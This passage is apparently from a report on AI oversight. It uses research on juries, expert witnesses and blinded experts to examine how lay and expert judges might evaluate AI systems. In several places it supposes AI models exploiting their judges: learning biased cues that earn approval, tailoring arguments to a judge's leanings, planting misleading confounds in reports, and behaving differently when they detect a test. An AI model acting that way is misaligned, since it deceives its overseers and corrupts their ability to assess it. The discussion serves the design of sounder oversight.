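Here b is the judge's bias, which is the same each time, and e is a random error that averages zero. The squared error is (b + e)² = b² + 2be + e². Because e averages zero, so does the middle term. The average of e² is the variance, a measure of how widely the judge's scores scatter. This leaves

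expected squared error = bias² + variance.

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. They assume that the haematologist's judgments are biased in favour of the developer, and that the bus driver's are unbiased but noisier.

| Judge | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haematologist | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 |
| Bus driver | 0 | 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Haematologist, after training doubles her bias | 3 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

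At first the haematologist is the better judge despite her bias. But the formula squares the bias, so doubling it quadruples that part of her error and makes her a much worse judge than the bus driver. An increase of only about 15%, to √3 (about 1.73), would make the two judges equally good, and any further increase would make the bus driver better.

Training can make the haematologist's scores more biased even if she judges answers the same way as before. Suppose she unknowingly adds half a point for every reassuring reference to a clinical guideline, relevant or not. An answer with three such references scores 1.5 points too high. If the developer trains the model to earn her approval, it may learn to include six, and her scores will then be three points too high.

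The bus driver's bias would stay at zero only if his judgment had no weakness that training could exploit. A model trained against him could create a bias, for example by using a friendly tone that earlier answers lacked. If this raised his scores by 2.5 points, his expected squared error would be 6.25 + 4 = 10.25, slightly worse than the haematologist's after training. Having no stake in the results did not protect the students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues. So a comparison of judges before training may not predict which will be better afterwards.

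The formula also gives harshness and leniency equal weight. A haematologist whose scores were 1.5 points too low would have the same expected squared error, 3.25, as one whose scores were 1.5 points too high. The consequences for a patient on warfarin are very different, because the harsh judge may reject some safe advice while the lenient one may approve advice that causes a bleed. A developer that cared most about preventing dangerous approvals would need to weight those errors more heavily, and might then prefer a harsh expert to an unbiased novice by a wider margin than under the formula.

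All these figures describe a single judge, and averaging over several would reduce the noise but not a bias they shared. The figures also assume that someone can measure the bias. If the developer knew that bias always raised the haematologist's scores by 1.5 points, it could subtract 1.5 and reduce the expected squared error to 1. In practice, her bias probably varies from one answer to another, and training can change the answers after someone has measured the bias. If training doubled the bias to 3 points, subtracting 1.5 would still leave her scores 1.5 points too high on average, and the expected squared error would be 3.25 again.

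## How well do juries handle technical evidence?

In about three-quarters of criminal trials, juries reach the verdict a professional judge would have reached, and complicated evidence doesn't seem to make disagreement much more common. In experiments with scientific evidence, however, both jurors and professional judges overlook serious flaws in research.

Like lay judges in an AI debate, jurors must choose between opposing accounts of matters they may not understand. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, recalls that the American judge Learned Hand asked in 1901 how a jury could decide between two experts who were called because the jury lacked their knowledge.

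### Agreement with professional judges

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American trial judges what verdict they would have given in cases that a jury decided. Their book, *The American Jury* (1966), covers 3,576 criminal trials. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the exercise with 318 trials from Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005). Both studies counted a hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

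| Outcome | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

In most disagreements, the judge would have convicted and the jury did not. Eisenberg and colleagues think juries demand stronger proof. When judges rated the prosecution's evidence at 4 on a seven-point scale, they would have convicted in 65% of cases, while juries convicted in about half. At 5, the figures were over 90% for judges and nearly 80% for juries. A jury can therefore understand the evidence as well as the judge does and still acquit. Similarly, two auditors who interpret an AI model's test results identically could disagree about whether to approve it because one requires stronger proof.

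Agreement also varied by place, from 88–89% in Los Angeles and Phoenix to 64–66% in Washington and the Bronx. Some of this variation may come from the mix of cases. If lawyers expect Bronx juries to acquit, they will take different cases to trial there.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

A judge and jury who agree may both be wrong. They would also agree fairly often by chance, because both convict most defendants. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculates that chance alone would produce 62% agreement in the newer trials. They actually agreed in 77% of cases, excluding hung juries.

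Spencer then estimates how accurate juries could be, without assuming that the judge is always right. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement rate of 77% gives a p of about 87%, which means about one verdict in eight is wrong. The equation has a second solution, 13%, because two deciders who were each wrong 87% of the time would agree just as often. Spencer uses the higher figure, but the agreement rate alone does not rule out the lower one.

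Judges' and juries' mistakes are probably related, since they hear the same witnesses and the same misleading evidence. If each were right only 80% of the time, they would agree in 77% of cases if both were wrong in 8.5% of cases. Spencer therefore treats 87% as a probable upper limit on jury accuracy, provided that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries. Under a more detailed model, which needs stronger assumptions, about 10% of convictions were wrong, with a standard error of three percentage points. The four courts were not a representative sample, so neither estimate applies to American juries in general.

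The same caution applies to people who assess AI systems. If two auditors both rely on a developer's faulty test records, their agreement is poor evidence that the model is safe.

### Does complexity increase disagreement?

If juries often failed to follow the evidence, we might expect them to disagree with judges more in complicated cases. Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges and jurors to rate how complex the evidence was.

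| Complexity of the evidence | Agreement, using judges' ratings | Agreement, using jurors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 76% of 172 cases | 84% of 45 cases |
| Medium | 81% of 104 cases | 75% of 214 cases |
| High | 54% of 13 cases | 81% of 16 cases |

There is no consistent trend, and legal complexity made little difference. The one low figure, 54%, comes from only 13 cases. Hans reports that other studies found judges and juries agreed about as often in complex trials as in simple ones, and infers that juror confusion is not the main cause of disagreement. But this inference assumes that the judge understands the evidence. If complicated science confused both judge and jury, they could agree just as often while being less accurate.

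Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, examined 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, and judged 11 of the verdicts to be highly or moderately defensible. In a trade secrets case, the jurors seemed mystified by the chemistry, but nearly all of them favoured a sensible verdict because they didn't need to understand the chemistry fully to decide the dispute. These are one scholar's assessments of a few unusual trials, but they show that someone judging a technical dispute may need to understand much less than the whole subject.

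Lempert blamed the worst verdicts partly on people in the courtroom other than the jurors. In one trial, several workers sued over asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos. The workers' expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the defence called nobody to explain that it progresses differently in different people. The jury compensated every worker as if all would become as ill as the sickest. A debate judge could make the same kind of mistake when the honest side leaves out an important fact.

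### Do jurors notice flawed science?

Psychologists test whether jurors can recognise poor research by giving people the same trial but changing the expert's study. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, recruited 223 Californians eligible for jury service. Each read a 16-page summary of a child abuse trial in which a defence expert described his own experiment on children's memories of a medical check-up.

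In the sound version, an interviewer who did not know the purpose of the experiment asked half the children neutral questions and the other half misleading ones. The flawed versions differed from it as follows:

- **No control group.** Every child heard misleading questions, so nobody could tell how many mistakes the children would have made anyway.
- **A confound.** The neutral questions were about central events and the misleading ones about minor details. Children might have done worse on the misleading questions only because details are harder to remember.
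- **Experimenter bias.** The interviewer knew what results the expert expected, and could have influenced the children's answers.

Participants rated the quality of the expert's evidence and answered factual questions about the experiment.

| Version of the study | Average rating out of 7 | Participants who correctly recalled the flawed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.85 | Not applicable |
| No control group | 3.77 | 93% |
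| Confound | 4.28 | 86% |
| Experimenter bias | 4.32 | 90% |

Only the missing control group lowered ratings by a statistically significant amount. The other two flawed versions were rated about half a point below the sound one, a difference that could be due to chance or to a weak sensitivity that the experiment was too small to confirm. An earlier experiment by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez, set in a workplace harassment case, produced the same pattern.

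Most participants who read about a confound or a biased interviewer could describe it correctly but apparently did not see why it mattered. A debate judge with this difficulty would need the honest side to explain the flaw as well as quote it.

None of the flaws had a detectable effect on verdicts, perhaps because the expert's study was only one part of the case. A more recent experiment, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, also found no effect of research quality on judgments of guilt, but its short case summaries contained no competing evidence and participants did not deliberate. Neither result rules out an effect of research quality in a real trial.

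Professional judges have shown no more skill than jurors at spotting flaws in a study. McAuliff and Duckworth describe an experiment in which judges decided whether to let an expert testify about a study of sexual harassment. The testimony would have been allowed by 17% of the judges who read a sound version of the study, 11% of those who read a version with no control group, 17% with a confound and 24% with a biased experimenter. These differences were not statistically significant. A yes-or-no ruling is a cruder measure than a seven-point rating, so the judges may have noticed more than their rulings show. But they very rarely mentioned the flaws when they explained their decisions.

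In a national survey, 91% of state judges said it was appropriate for them to decide which scientific evidence a jury may hear. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that it must be possible for evidence to prove a theory wrong, and only 4% adequately understood error rates. Despite their legal expertise, these judges were close to laypeople in their knowledge of research methods. Judges and juries may therefore miss the same flaws in scientific evidence, which is another reason to doubt that their agreement shows accuracy in such cases.

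Courts rely on cross-examination to expose weak evidence, but it did not make 192 mock jurors better at telling good testing from bad in an experiment by Chorn and Kovera (2019), which Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises. A lawyer questioned an expert about the reliability of an intelligence test and about whether the tester had known what result to expect. When the testing had these problems, the expert openly acknowledged them. Palo Alto University also notes that mock jurors in earlier research were less critical of scientific evidence when it was presented in a trial, perhaps because they assumed that a court would admit only valid evidence. An auditor might make a similar assumption about a safety report that a developer's own reviewers had approved.

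Opposing experts have had mixed success in helping jurors judge technical evidence. In an experiment by Levett and Kovera, an opposing expert's testimony made mock jurors more sceptical of the first expert whether that expert's research was good or bad, and helped them only slightly, if at all, to spot a missing control group. Mitchell and Garrett found that an opposing expert could cancel out fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to use or that it excluded the defendant. General testimony about fingerprint methods and examiners' error rates was less effective. The jurors may have found a specific objection to the evidence easier to use than a general warning.

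Jurors also have trouble with probabilities. Suppose a DNA profile found at a crime scene matches 1% of the population, including the defendant. If the other evidence gave a juror odds of 1:19 that the defendant was the source, the match should multiply those odds by 100, giving 100:19, or a probability of 84%. Concluding that the defendant is 99% likely to be the source because only 1% of people match is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The opposite mistake is to ignore the match because many other people would match too. Someone reviewing alerts from an automated monitor could commit the prosecutor's fallacy by assuming that, if the monitor flags 1% of an AI system's harmless actions, a flagged action is 99% likely to be harmful.

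### Jurors who know the subject

Some jurors already know about the subject from their work. Shari Seidman Diamond, Mary Rose, Beth Murphy and colleagues studied how real juries use such knowledge, using video recordings of deliberations in 50 civil cases in Arizona. Hans reports that jurors differed in how well they understood the evidence, but those who understood it best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. In separate research with mock juries, Diamond and Casper found that people with relevant knowledge were more likely to lead the discussion.

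Arizona also lets jurors submit written questions to witnesses. Across the 50 trials, jurors submitted 257 questions to experts. Only 5.8% were about the expert's credentials or experience, while a third were about what had caused the harm in dispute. These jurors were trying to assess the experts' testimony instead of trusting whoever had the more impressive CV. They may still have missed errors in the testimony.

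A knowledgeable juror can also act as a witness whom nobody has examined. A nurse on the asbestos jury might have prevented the mistake by telling the others that the disease progresses at different rates. But a nurse who remembered only severe cases could have made it worse. An expert witness testifies under oath, and the opposing lawyer can challenge each claim, but the lawyers do not hear what a nurse tells the other jurors in private. Her influence would also depend on how much the others trusted her job title, even if her experience was out of date or from a different branch of nursing.

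In a debate, the haematologist in the warfarin dispute might likewise reject a correct argument because it conflicts with something she learned years ago, and the debaters could not reply if she never mentioned it. She could reduce that risk by writing down any outside facts she was relying on and letting both sides respond before she decided.

### Special and blue ribbon juries

English courts used to choose some jurors for their competence. Members of these special juries came from higher social ranks or, in commercial cases, were often merchants who understood the trade. In the eighteenth century, the judge Lord Mansfield relied on such merchants to help settle questions about commercial custom. Parliament abolished most special juries in 1949, and the last kind, for commercial cases in the City of London, ended in 1971.

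American courts also used special juries. In New York, where they became known as blue ribbon juries, officials chose members from the ordinary jury list after interviewing them and checking their qualifications. In *Fay v. New York* (1947), two union officials convicted of extortion argued that this process left too few manual workers on the panel. They also pointed to figures from the 1930s in which special juries convicted far more often than ordinary ones.

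The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. The majority found no proof that officials had deliberately excluded people because of their economic position. The dissenters objected to any jury limited to the people officials considered best qualified, because such a jury could not represent the community. The conviction figures do not show whether blue ribbon juries were biased, because these juries might have leaned towards the prosecution, understood the evidence better, or received cases with stronger evidence.

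New York abolished its special "blue ribbon" juries in 1965, and in 1968 Congress required federal courts to select jurors at random from a fair cross-section of the community. According to Hans, special juries fell out of use as lawmakers came to value juries that reflect the community's views, although no court has ruled that special juries violate the US Constitution. Nobody seems to have abandoned them because evidence showed that they understood technical cases no better than ordinary juries.

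Proposals to revive special juries for complex cases continue. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, count them among the more controversial remedies. They warn that such juries would be less diverse, that one expert juror could dominate, and that educated people have biases too. Hans adds that well-educated people may be especially good at interpreting science to suit themselves, but the evidence for this is weak, so the other objections are stronger. An unrepresentative jury is less of a problem for questions of fact, such as whether ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely on warfarin, than for questions of value, such as how much extra risk a chatbot may expose patients to.

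### Screening jurors for bias

Before an American trial, the lawyers and judge question potential jurors to find out whether they can decide the case fairly. This process, called voir dire, is best at detecting openly stated attitudes and connections to the case. It may miss biases that jurors don't recognise or choose to hide.

The questions also have to be the right ones. In one lawsuit over whether the weedkiller Roundup had caused a man's cancer, the questionnaire covered training in chemistry, toxicology, statistics and several other fields, but not general trust in science. Yet Hans and colleagues found that mock jurors with more reservations about science understood DNA evidence less well, while enthusiasm about what science could achieve made no difference.

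Professional consultants advise lawyers on which jurors to reject. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested how well three of them could predict individual jurors' verdicts in a mock case about unfair dismissal. The jurors, recruited online, filled in a questionnaire, read a summary of the case and chose a side. The consultants saw only the questionnaires and the case materials. By majority vote, they correctly predicted the verdicts of 69% of 137 jurors, while a simple machine-learning model got 82% right. The study's figures imply that predicting the more popular verdict for every juror would have been right about 57% of the time.

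The model had learned from 273 other jurors' verdicts in the same case, an important advantage that lawyers do not have before a trial. But a developer choosing judges for AI debates could collect such data by asking candidates to judge practice cases first.

The most useful questions were about attitudes, such as whether diversity initiatives unfairly favour some groups and which side would find it harder to persuade the juror. Adding race and gender to the model did not improve its accuracy. Murthy and colleagues tested only one mock case, but demographics were also a weak guide in studies of real trials. In the trials that Eisenberg and colleagues studied, juries that acquitted against the judge's view had a higher average share of Black members, 37% compared with 20–23% in other cases. After accounting for the strength of the evidence and other case features, the researchers found no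 reliable sign that more Black jurors made conviction less likely. Juries with more men were somewhat more likely to convict, but this result was significant in only some versions of the analysis. The strength of the evidence mattered far more. These are averages for whole juries, so they could miss differences between individual jurors.

Even an accurate prediction does not prove that a juror would ignore contrary evidence. To test that, researchers would have to give the same juror both strong and weak evidence. Predictability is also a risk when the advocate is an AI system. If a short questionnaire reveals which way someone leans, an AI debater with access to the answers could choose arguments to suit that person.

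### Advocates who learn from every verdict

Trial lawyers have few chances to learn a jury's weaknesses. They receive one verdict from each jury, often after months of work, and face different jurors in the next case. An AI system in training can receive millions of verdicts from the same AI judge, or from a reward model that imitates the same group of people. If a misleading argument worked, a lawyer might reuse it in a few trials, but training would make the AI system use it whenever it earned a reward.

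The accuracy of juries in ordinary trials is a poor guide to how well similar people would oversee an AI system. Suppose jurors never notice confounds, but only 2% of cases depend on a study that contains one. They would get at most 2% of verdicts wrong because of this weakness. If an AI system learned to include a decisive confound in 40% of its reports, the same jurors could be wrong in 40% of cases while being just as careful as before.

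Jurors' difficulties with research methods are more likely to carry over to AI oversight. Suppose a developer claims its new chatbot gives safer medical advice than the old one, but tested the new one on easier questions and told the graders which chatbot was which. The bus driver could read both facts in the report and still not realise they undermine the comparison. A critic could explain the problem to him, but the experiment on cross-examination suggests he might not make good use of the explanation.

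A developer could use new judges for each round of training, as courts use a new jury for each trial. This would make it harder for an AI system to exploit one person's habits, such as a fondness for medical anecdotes. It would do much less about weaknesses most people share, such as the predictable way the students in Wen and colleagues' study tested programs.

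## How partisan are expert witnesses, and what reduces it?

Expert witnesses tend to favour the side that hires them. Experienced professionals did so even in an experiment that assigned them to a side at random. Hiding from experts who is paying them should remove this bias, but not the opinions they already hold, and it is hard to do when they are assessing an AI system.

As early as 1910, a law journal article described "constant complaining and mistrust" of expert witnesses among judges, juries and lawyers (quoted in Saks, 2023). AI oversight has the same problem whenever a judge needs an expert to explain the evidence. If the developer and the patients' group each bring a haematologist to the warfarin dispute, and the two disagree, the bus driver has to decide which to believe.

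### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another while remaining a novice. He calls a statement exoteric if the novice can check it and esoteric if only specialists can. The driver can check that the warfarin leaflet warns against ibuprofen, but not that a trial adjusted properly for patients' ages. Experts' arguments usually depend on many esoteric statements, so a novice can rarely check every step. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that might still help the novice: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other people's assessments of the two experts, signs of bias, and track records.

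A novice who can't fully follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a sign, though not proof, of greater expertise. He is warier of quick and fluent answers, because coaching can produce them. Dialectical superiority would be a weaker sign in AI debates, because an AI debater trained to win might have a reply to everything whether or not it was right.

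Agreement from other experts helps only if they did more than repeat one another. Suppose expert X says that the ibuprofen advice is dangerous, and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement should multiply the driver's odds that the advice is dangerous by

P(Y agrees, given X's opinion and that X is right) / P(Y agrees, given X's opinion and that X is wrong).

If Y always repeats X, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement does not change the odds. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so when X is right and when X is wrong. If the driver starts at even odds and each expert is right 80% of the time, X's opinion alone should make him 80% sure. Agreement from an independent Y would raise that to 94%, but agreement from a Y who only follows X would leave it at 80%.

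Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion that depends on another can still add something. For example, if expert Y follows expert X only after carefully checking X's record, Y's agreement is plausibly some evidence of how reliable X is.

Credentials are a form of agreement too, since they show that established members of a field approved of someone's training. They are worth little if the field is unsound. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who questioned how much expertise the credentials of mental health professionals reflect.

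As evidence of bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. A novice can often find out who paid an expert, but will struggle to detect a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding.

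Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that a novice can't assess now can become easy to check later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Similarly, if a haematologist had predicted which of a chatbot's answers would lead to bleeds, the driver could later compare her predictions with hospital records. This doesn't help when nobody can check a claim until after the verdict.

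The legal scholar Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that novices cannot use this kind of evidence well. Opposing experts often both have impressive credentials, and a novice can't tell whose are worth more. Goldman cites Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy where people will pay a lot for a convincing one, as they do in court. Brewer preferred that whoever decides a scientific dispute understand the science. Goldman claims only that novices sometimes have good reasons for their choice, not that they usually choose well.

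*Experts* is about judging the people who testify. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes Goldman and his successors as right to consider the alternative, in which the novice tries to settle the issue directly, extremely unpromising. AI debate is meant to make that alternative workable by reducing the issue to something the novice can check. When the debaters can't do that, the judge has to rely on Goldman's five kinds of evidence, but an AI debater has no medical degree or consulting fees to consider.

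### Experts who drift towards their side

In studies of real cases, opposing experts often give the same offender different risk scores, each favouring their own side. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that these studies cannot explain why. Lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way, or experts may drift towards whoever hires them, an effect called adversarial allegiance.

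To separate these explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about who had hired them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on assessing sex offenders if they agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. Weeks later, each practitioner met a real lawyer and scored offenders' files, believing they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The researchers had assigned the sides at random and given everyone the same four files.

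Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The researchers measured the difference as

d = (prosecution average − defence average) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation describes how much scores vary among experts on the same side. The largest value of d was 0.85. If the scores followed a bell curve, an expert hired by the prosecution would give a higher score than one hired by the defence about 73% of the time, instead of the 50% we would expect without allegiance.

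The experts used the PCL-R, on which a clinician rates psychopathic traits, and the more standardised Static-99R. Allegiance was more evident on the PCL-R, which leaves more to the clinician's judgment. But evaluators can still choose how to present a standardised score. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators for *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (2015) and found that they reported and interpreted scores differently depending on which side they usually worked for. Two people evaluating an AI system could likewise agree that it gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations, but one might compare that rate with a worse chatbot's and the other with a pharmacist's.

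If the correct score lay midway between the two sides' averages, even the largest allegiance effect caused less error than ordinary disagreement among experts. Each side's bias would be 0.425 standard deviations, or 0.18 when squared, compared with a variance of 1 among experts on the same side.

Not every expert in the experiment showed allegiance, and those who did may not have known it. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) reports that participants knew about allegiance in general but often had a "blind spot" about their own. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the blind spot persisted even after the researchers sent participants their scores to compare with others'. Asking the haematologist whether her fees influence her would therefore tell us little.

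Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Each participant read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and then rated the allegation's credibility out of 100. The average rating was about 20 for those hired by the defence, 27 for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 for the court. These differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060). Participants hired by the defence did put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer, but this difference only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

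The letters from the two sides also argued for their own positions, so some participants may have been persuaded by the argument without feeling any loyalty. Half the participants had to list the evidence in a grid and mark whether each item fitted three competing explanations, a method that intelligence analysts use to counter bias. The grid made no detectable difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same materials. Only one set produced allegiance.

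Allegiance can also affect the person who gives the verdict. In arbitration, a private alternative to going to court, each side usually appoints one of the arbitrators. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, described an imaginary dispute to professional arbitrators and randomly varied whether they knew who had appointed them. Among the 266 participants reported in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, those who knew that one side had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay costs. Deciding who pays costs involves a lot of discretion, so the effect may be smaller on questions with clearer answers. The experiment can't show how far other tribunal members would correct a biased colleague.

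### What sways the people listening

Lay listeners rely more on an expert's credentials when they can't follow the testimony. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's cancer. The worker's expert had either outstanding or more modest credentials, and gave the same evidence either in plain language (mentioning liver disease in animals, for example) or in technical terms such as "hepatomegaly".

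Stronger credentials made the expert more persuasive only when he used technical language. When he spoke plainly, jurors relied mainly on the content of his testimony. Each version had only 12 to 16 jurors, who saw no cross-examination and did not deliberate, so the experiment is modest evidence about real trials. Still, it suggests that a well-qualified expert with a weak argument could gain by being hard to understand. Someone running an AI debate could require debaters to use plain language, although a plain explanation can also be wrong.

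Jurors notice signs of partisanship as well. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments that varied an expert's fee, credentials and number of previous court appearances. Mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who were highly paid and testified often, and this "hired gun" effect was most likely when the testimony was complex. Their suspicion is reasonable given the research on allegiance, but high fees and frequent appearances can also be signs of skill, so a juror who disbelieves every well-paid expert will reject some correct testimony.

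Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors judge expert testimony, and found that it mostly made them sceptical of good and bad research alike. Jurors read a trial transcript in which the prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or an expert who specifically addressed the methods of the defence expert's research. They convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed the methods.

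If opposing experts have the same effect in AI oversight, a developer with a sound safety case could lose support simply because its critics had hired an expert. Experiments testing whether a critic makes judges more discerning need to include sound cases as well as flawed ones, because judges who had only become more distrustful would also reject more of the flawed cases.

### Appointing a neutral expert

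A court can appoint its own expert, so that neither side chooses or pays the expert directly. This removes the expert's reason to favour one side. In an AI debate, the organisers could appoint a haematologist to explain the medical evidence to a lay judge, such as a bus driver. For a disputed safety claim, a regulator could appoint someone to examine the model.

Robertson (2010) notes in *Blind Expertise* that reformers have widely proposed court-appointed experts, but that the practice has not caught on in the United States and raises legitimate concerns about accuracy. A neutral expert can still be wrong. If specialists disagree, the court's choice of expert may settle the dispute before anyone hears the evidence, and the driver might never learn that a different haematologist would have said the opposite.

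There is also little experimental evidence that court-appointed experts take a middle position. In the German experiment, participants hired by the court did not differ significantly from those hired by either side in their ratings or in the evidence they emphasised. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it couldn't test accuracy because the case had no correct answer.

Appointing the same expert repeatedly is also riskier in AI oversight than in court, because a model trained on that expert's verdicts could learn to exploit the expert's errors and biases (judge hacking).

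### Questioning experts together

Some courts, notably in Australia, question opposing experts together, a practice known as concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet beforehand and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. They then testify side by side and can respond to each other as well as to the judge and lawyers.

Direct exchange should make it easier to see which expert answers objections and which leaves them unanswered, a difference Goldman calls dialectical superiority. The joint statement may help even more. If both haematologists accept that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding and disagree only about how often the chatbot fails to mention it, the driver has a much narrower question to decide.

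However, support for questioning experts together comes mainly from the opinions of judges, lawyers and experts who have taken part. Their approval doesn't show that the practice makes verdicts more accurate, though they may be right that it saves time and clarifies disputes. A confident expert could also dominate a hesitant one who knows more. And each side still chooses its own expert, so the practice doesn't stop lawyers from picking partisans.

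AI evaluators could repeat the disputed test in front of the judge, which medical experts in court usually can't do. The evaluators for the developer and the patients' group could agree on a set of questions about warfarin, put them to the model and count how many answers mention bleeding. The driver could then see the evidence on part of a technical dispute for himself. This would work less well for rare failures, or for a model that behaved differently when it detected a test.

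### Hiding who is paying

Robertson proposed a different remedy, in which a party can hire an expert without the expert knowing which side is asking. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* describes the steps:

1. A lawyer tells an intermediary what qualifications the expert needs and supplies a file of the facts.
2. The intermediary finds a qualified expert who is willing to testify for either side.
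3. The expert reads the file and writes an opinion without knowing who asked for it.
4. The lawyer reads the opinion and decides whether to use it in court.

The procedure also addresses partisan selection, because the intermediary chooses the expert. Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014), explains that lawyers can often predict what an expert will say from past cases, publications and word of mouth. He cites a study in which only 21% of doctors who frequently testified about brain injuries at birth worked about equally for both sides.

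Lawyers can also consult several experts and present only the most favourable. If one haematologist in five would call the chatbot's advice safe, a developer that consulted five at random would have a 67% chance of finding at least one who would say so. The patients' group would easily find one who disagreed, and the driver would see one expert on each side even though the profession was split four to one.

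Under Robertson's rule, a party that presents a blinded opinion must disclose any other blinded opinions it obtained on the same question. A party that presents no blinded opinion can keep an unfavourable one secret and hire an ordinary expert instead. Robertson defends this secrecy because parties would be less willing to try blinding if a bad result could be used against them. In AI safety, though, the unfavourable opinion may be the one the public most needs to know about. A regulator could require developers to register each blinded assessment in advance and publish the result.

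Robertson also argues that two blinded experts can be safer than one court-appointed expert. Suppose each side commissions one blinded opinion, each expert is wrong 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who receives a favourable opinion? | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the side that is right | 90.25% |
| Both sides | 4.75% |
| Neither side | 4.75% |
| Only the side that is wrong | 0.25% |

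A single appointed expert would give the judge the wrong answer in 5% of cases. Two blinded experts would both give the wrong answer in only 0.25% of cases, but they would disagree in another 9.5%, leaving the judge without clear guidance. Most of this advantage would disappear if the experts had learned the same mistake.

Blinding makes experts more persuasive. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a medical malpractice trial with an expert on each side. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for whichever side called one. The share of jurors finding negligence would therefore rise from 46% to about 63% if the patient called the blinded expert, and fall to about 30% if the doctor did.

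Robertson and Yokum had written the case so that the doctor was negligent. A blinded expert for the doctor therefore moved jurors further from the right verdict. In practice, a party with a bad case should rarely receive a favourable blinded opinion, so jurors would have some reason to trust blinded experts more. The experiment measured only that extra trust, because the researchers randomly chose which expert to describe as blinded.

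*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* reports that blinded experts also seemed more credible when mock jurors deliberated, although other facts of the case and jurors' competing values still mattered. In a criminal case, a blinded expert called by the defence made acquittal more likely, but one called by the prosecution gave it no similar advantage.

Courts and tribunals have little practical experience to add. The organisation CPR has arbitration rules that let each side choose an arbitrator without the arbitrator learning which side chose them. Thomas Davis, an arbitration lawyer, wrote in 2017 that there were no reported cases of anyone using these rules.

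### Where blinding would fail with AI

An intermediary could blind an assessment of the chatbot by choosing a haematologist and sending her a set of medical conversations without naming the model. She would write down her verdict before learning whether the developer or the patients' group had asked for it. This is cheap and practical for judging individual answers.

Blinding fails if the expert can guess who is asking. A file containing only the chatbot's best answers would suggest that the developer had prepared it, and could mislead her even if she didn't notice the selection. Both sides should therefore agree on the file, or the intermediary should draw the conversations at random. She might also recognise a well-known chatbot from its style. Mixing in answers from other systems would make this harder, and some of those answers could contain known errors to test how many she catches.

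Irrelevant context can bias an expert even when she doesn't know who is paying. Robertson cites research in which the same fingerprint examiner gave inconsistent opinions on the same task, depending on what else they knew about the case. Similarly, a haematologist might judge an AI's answer more harshly if she had read that a patient sued the developer. The intermediary should leave out the lawsuit but include the patient's age and other medicines, which she needs to assess the advice.

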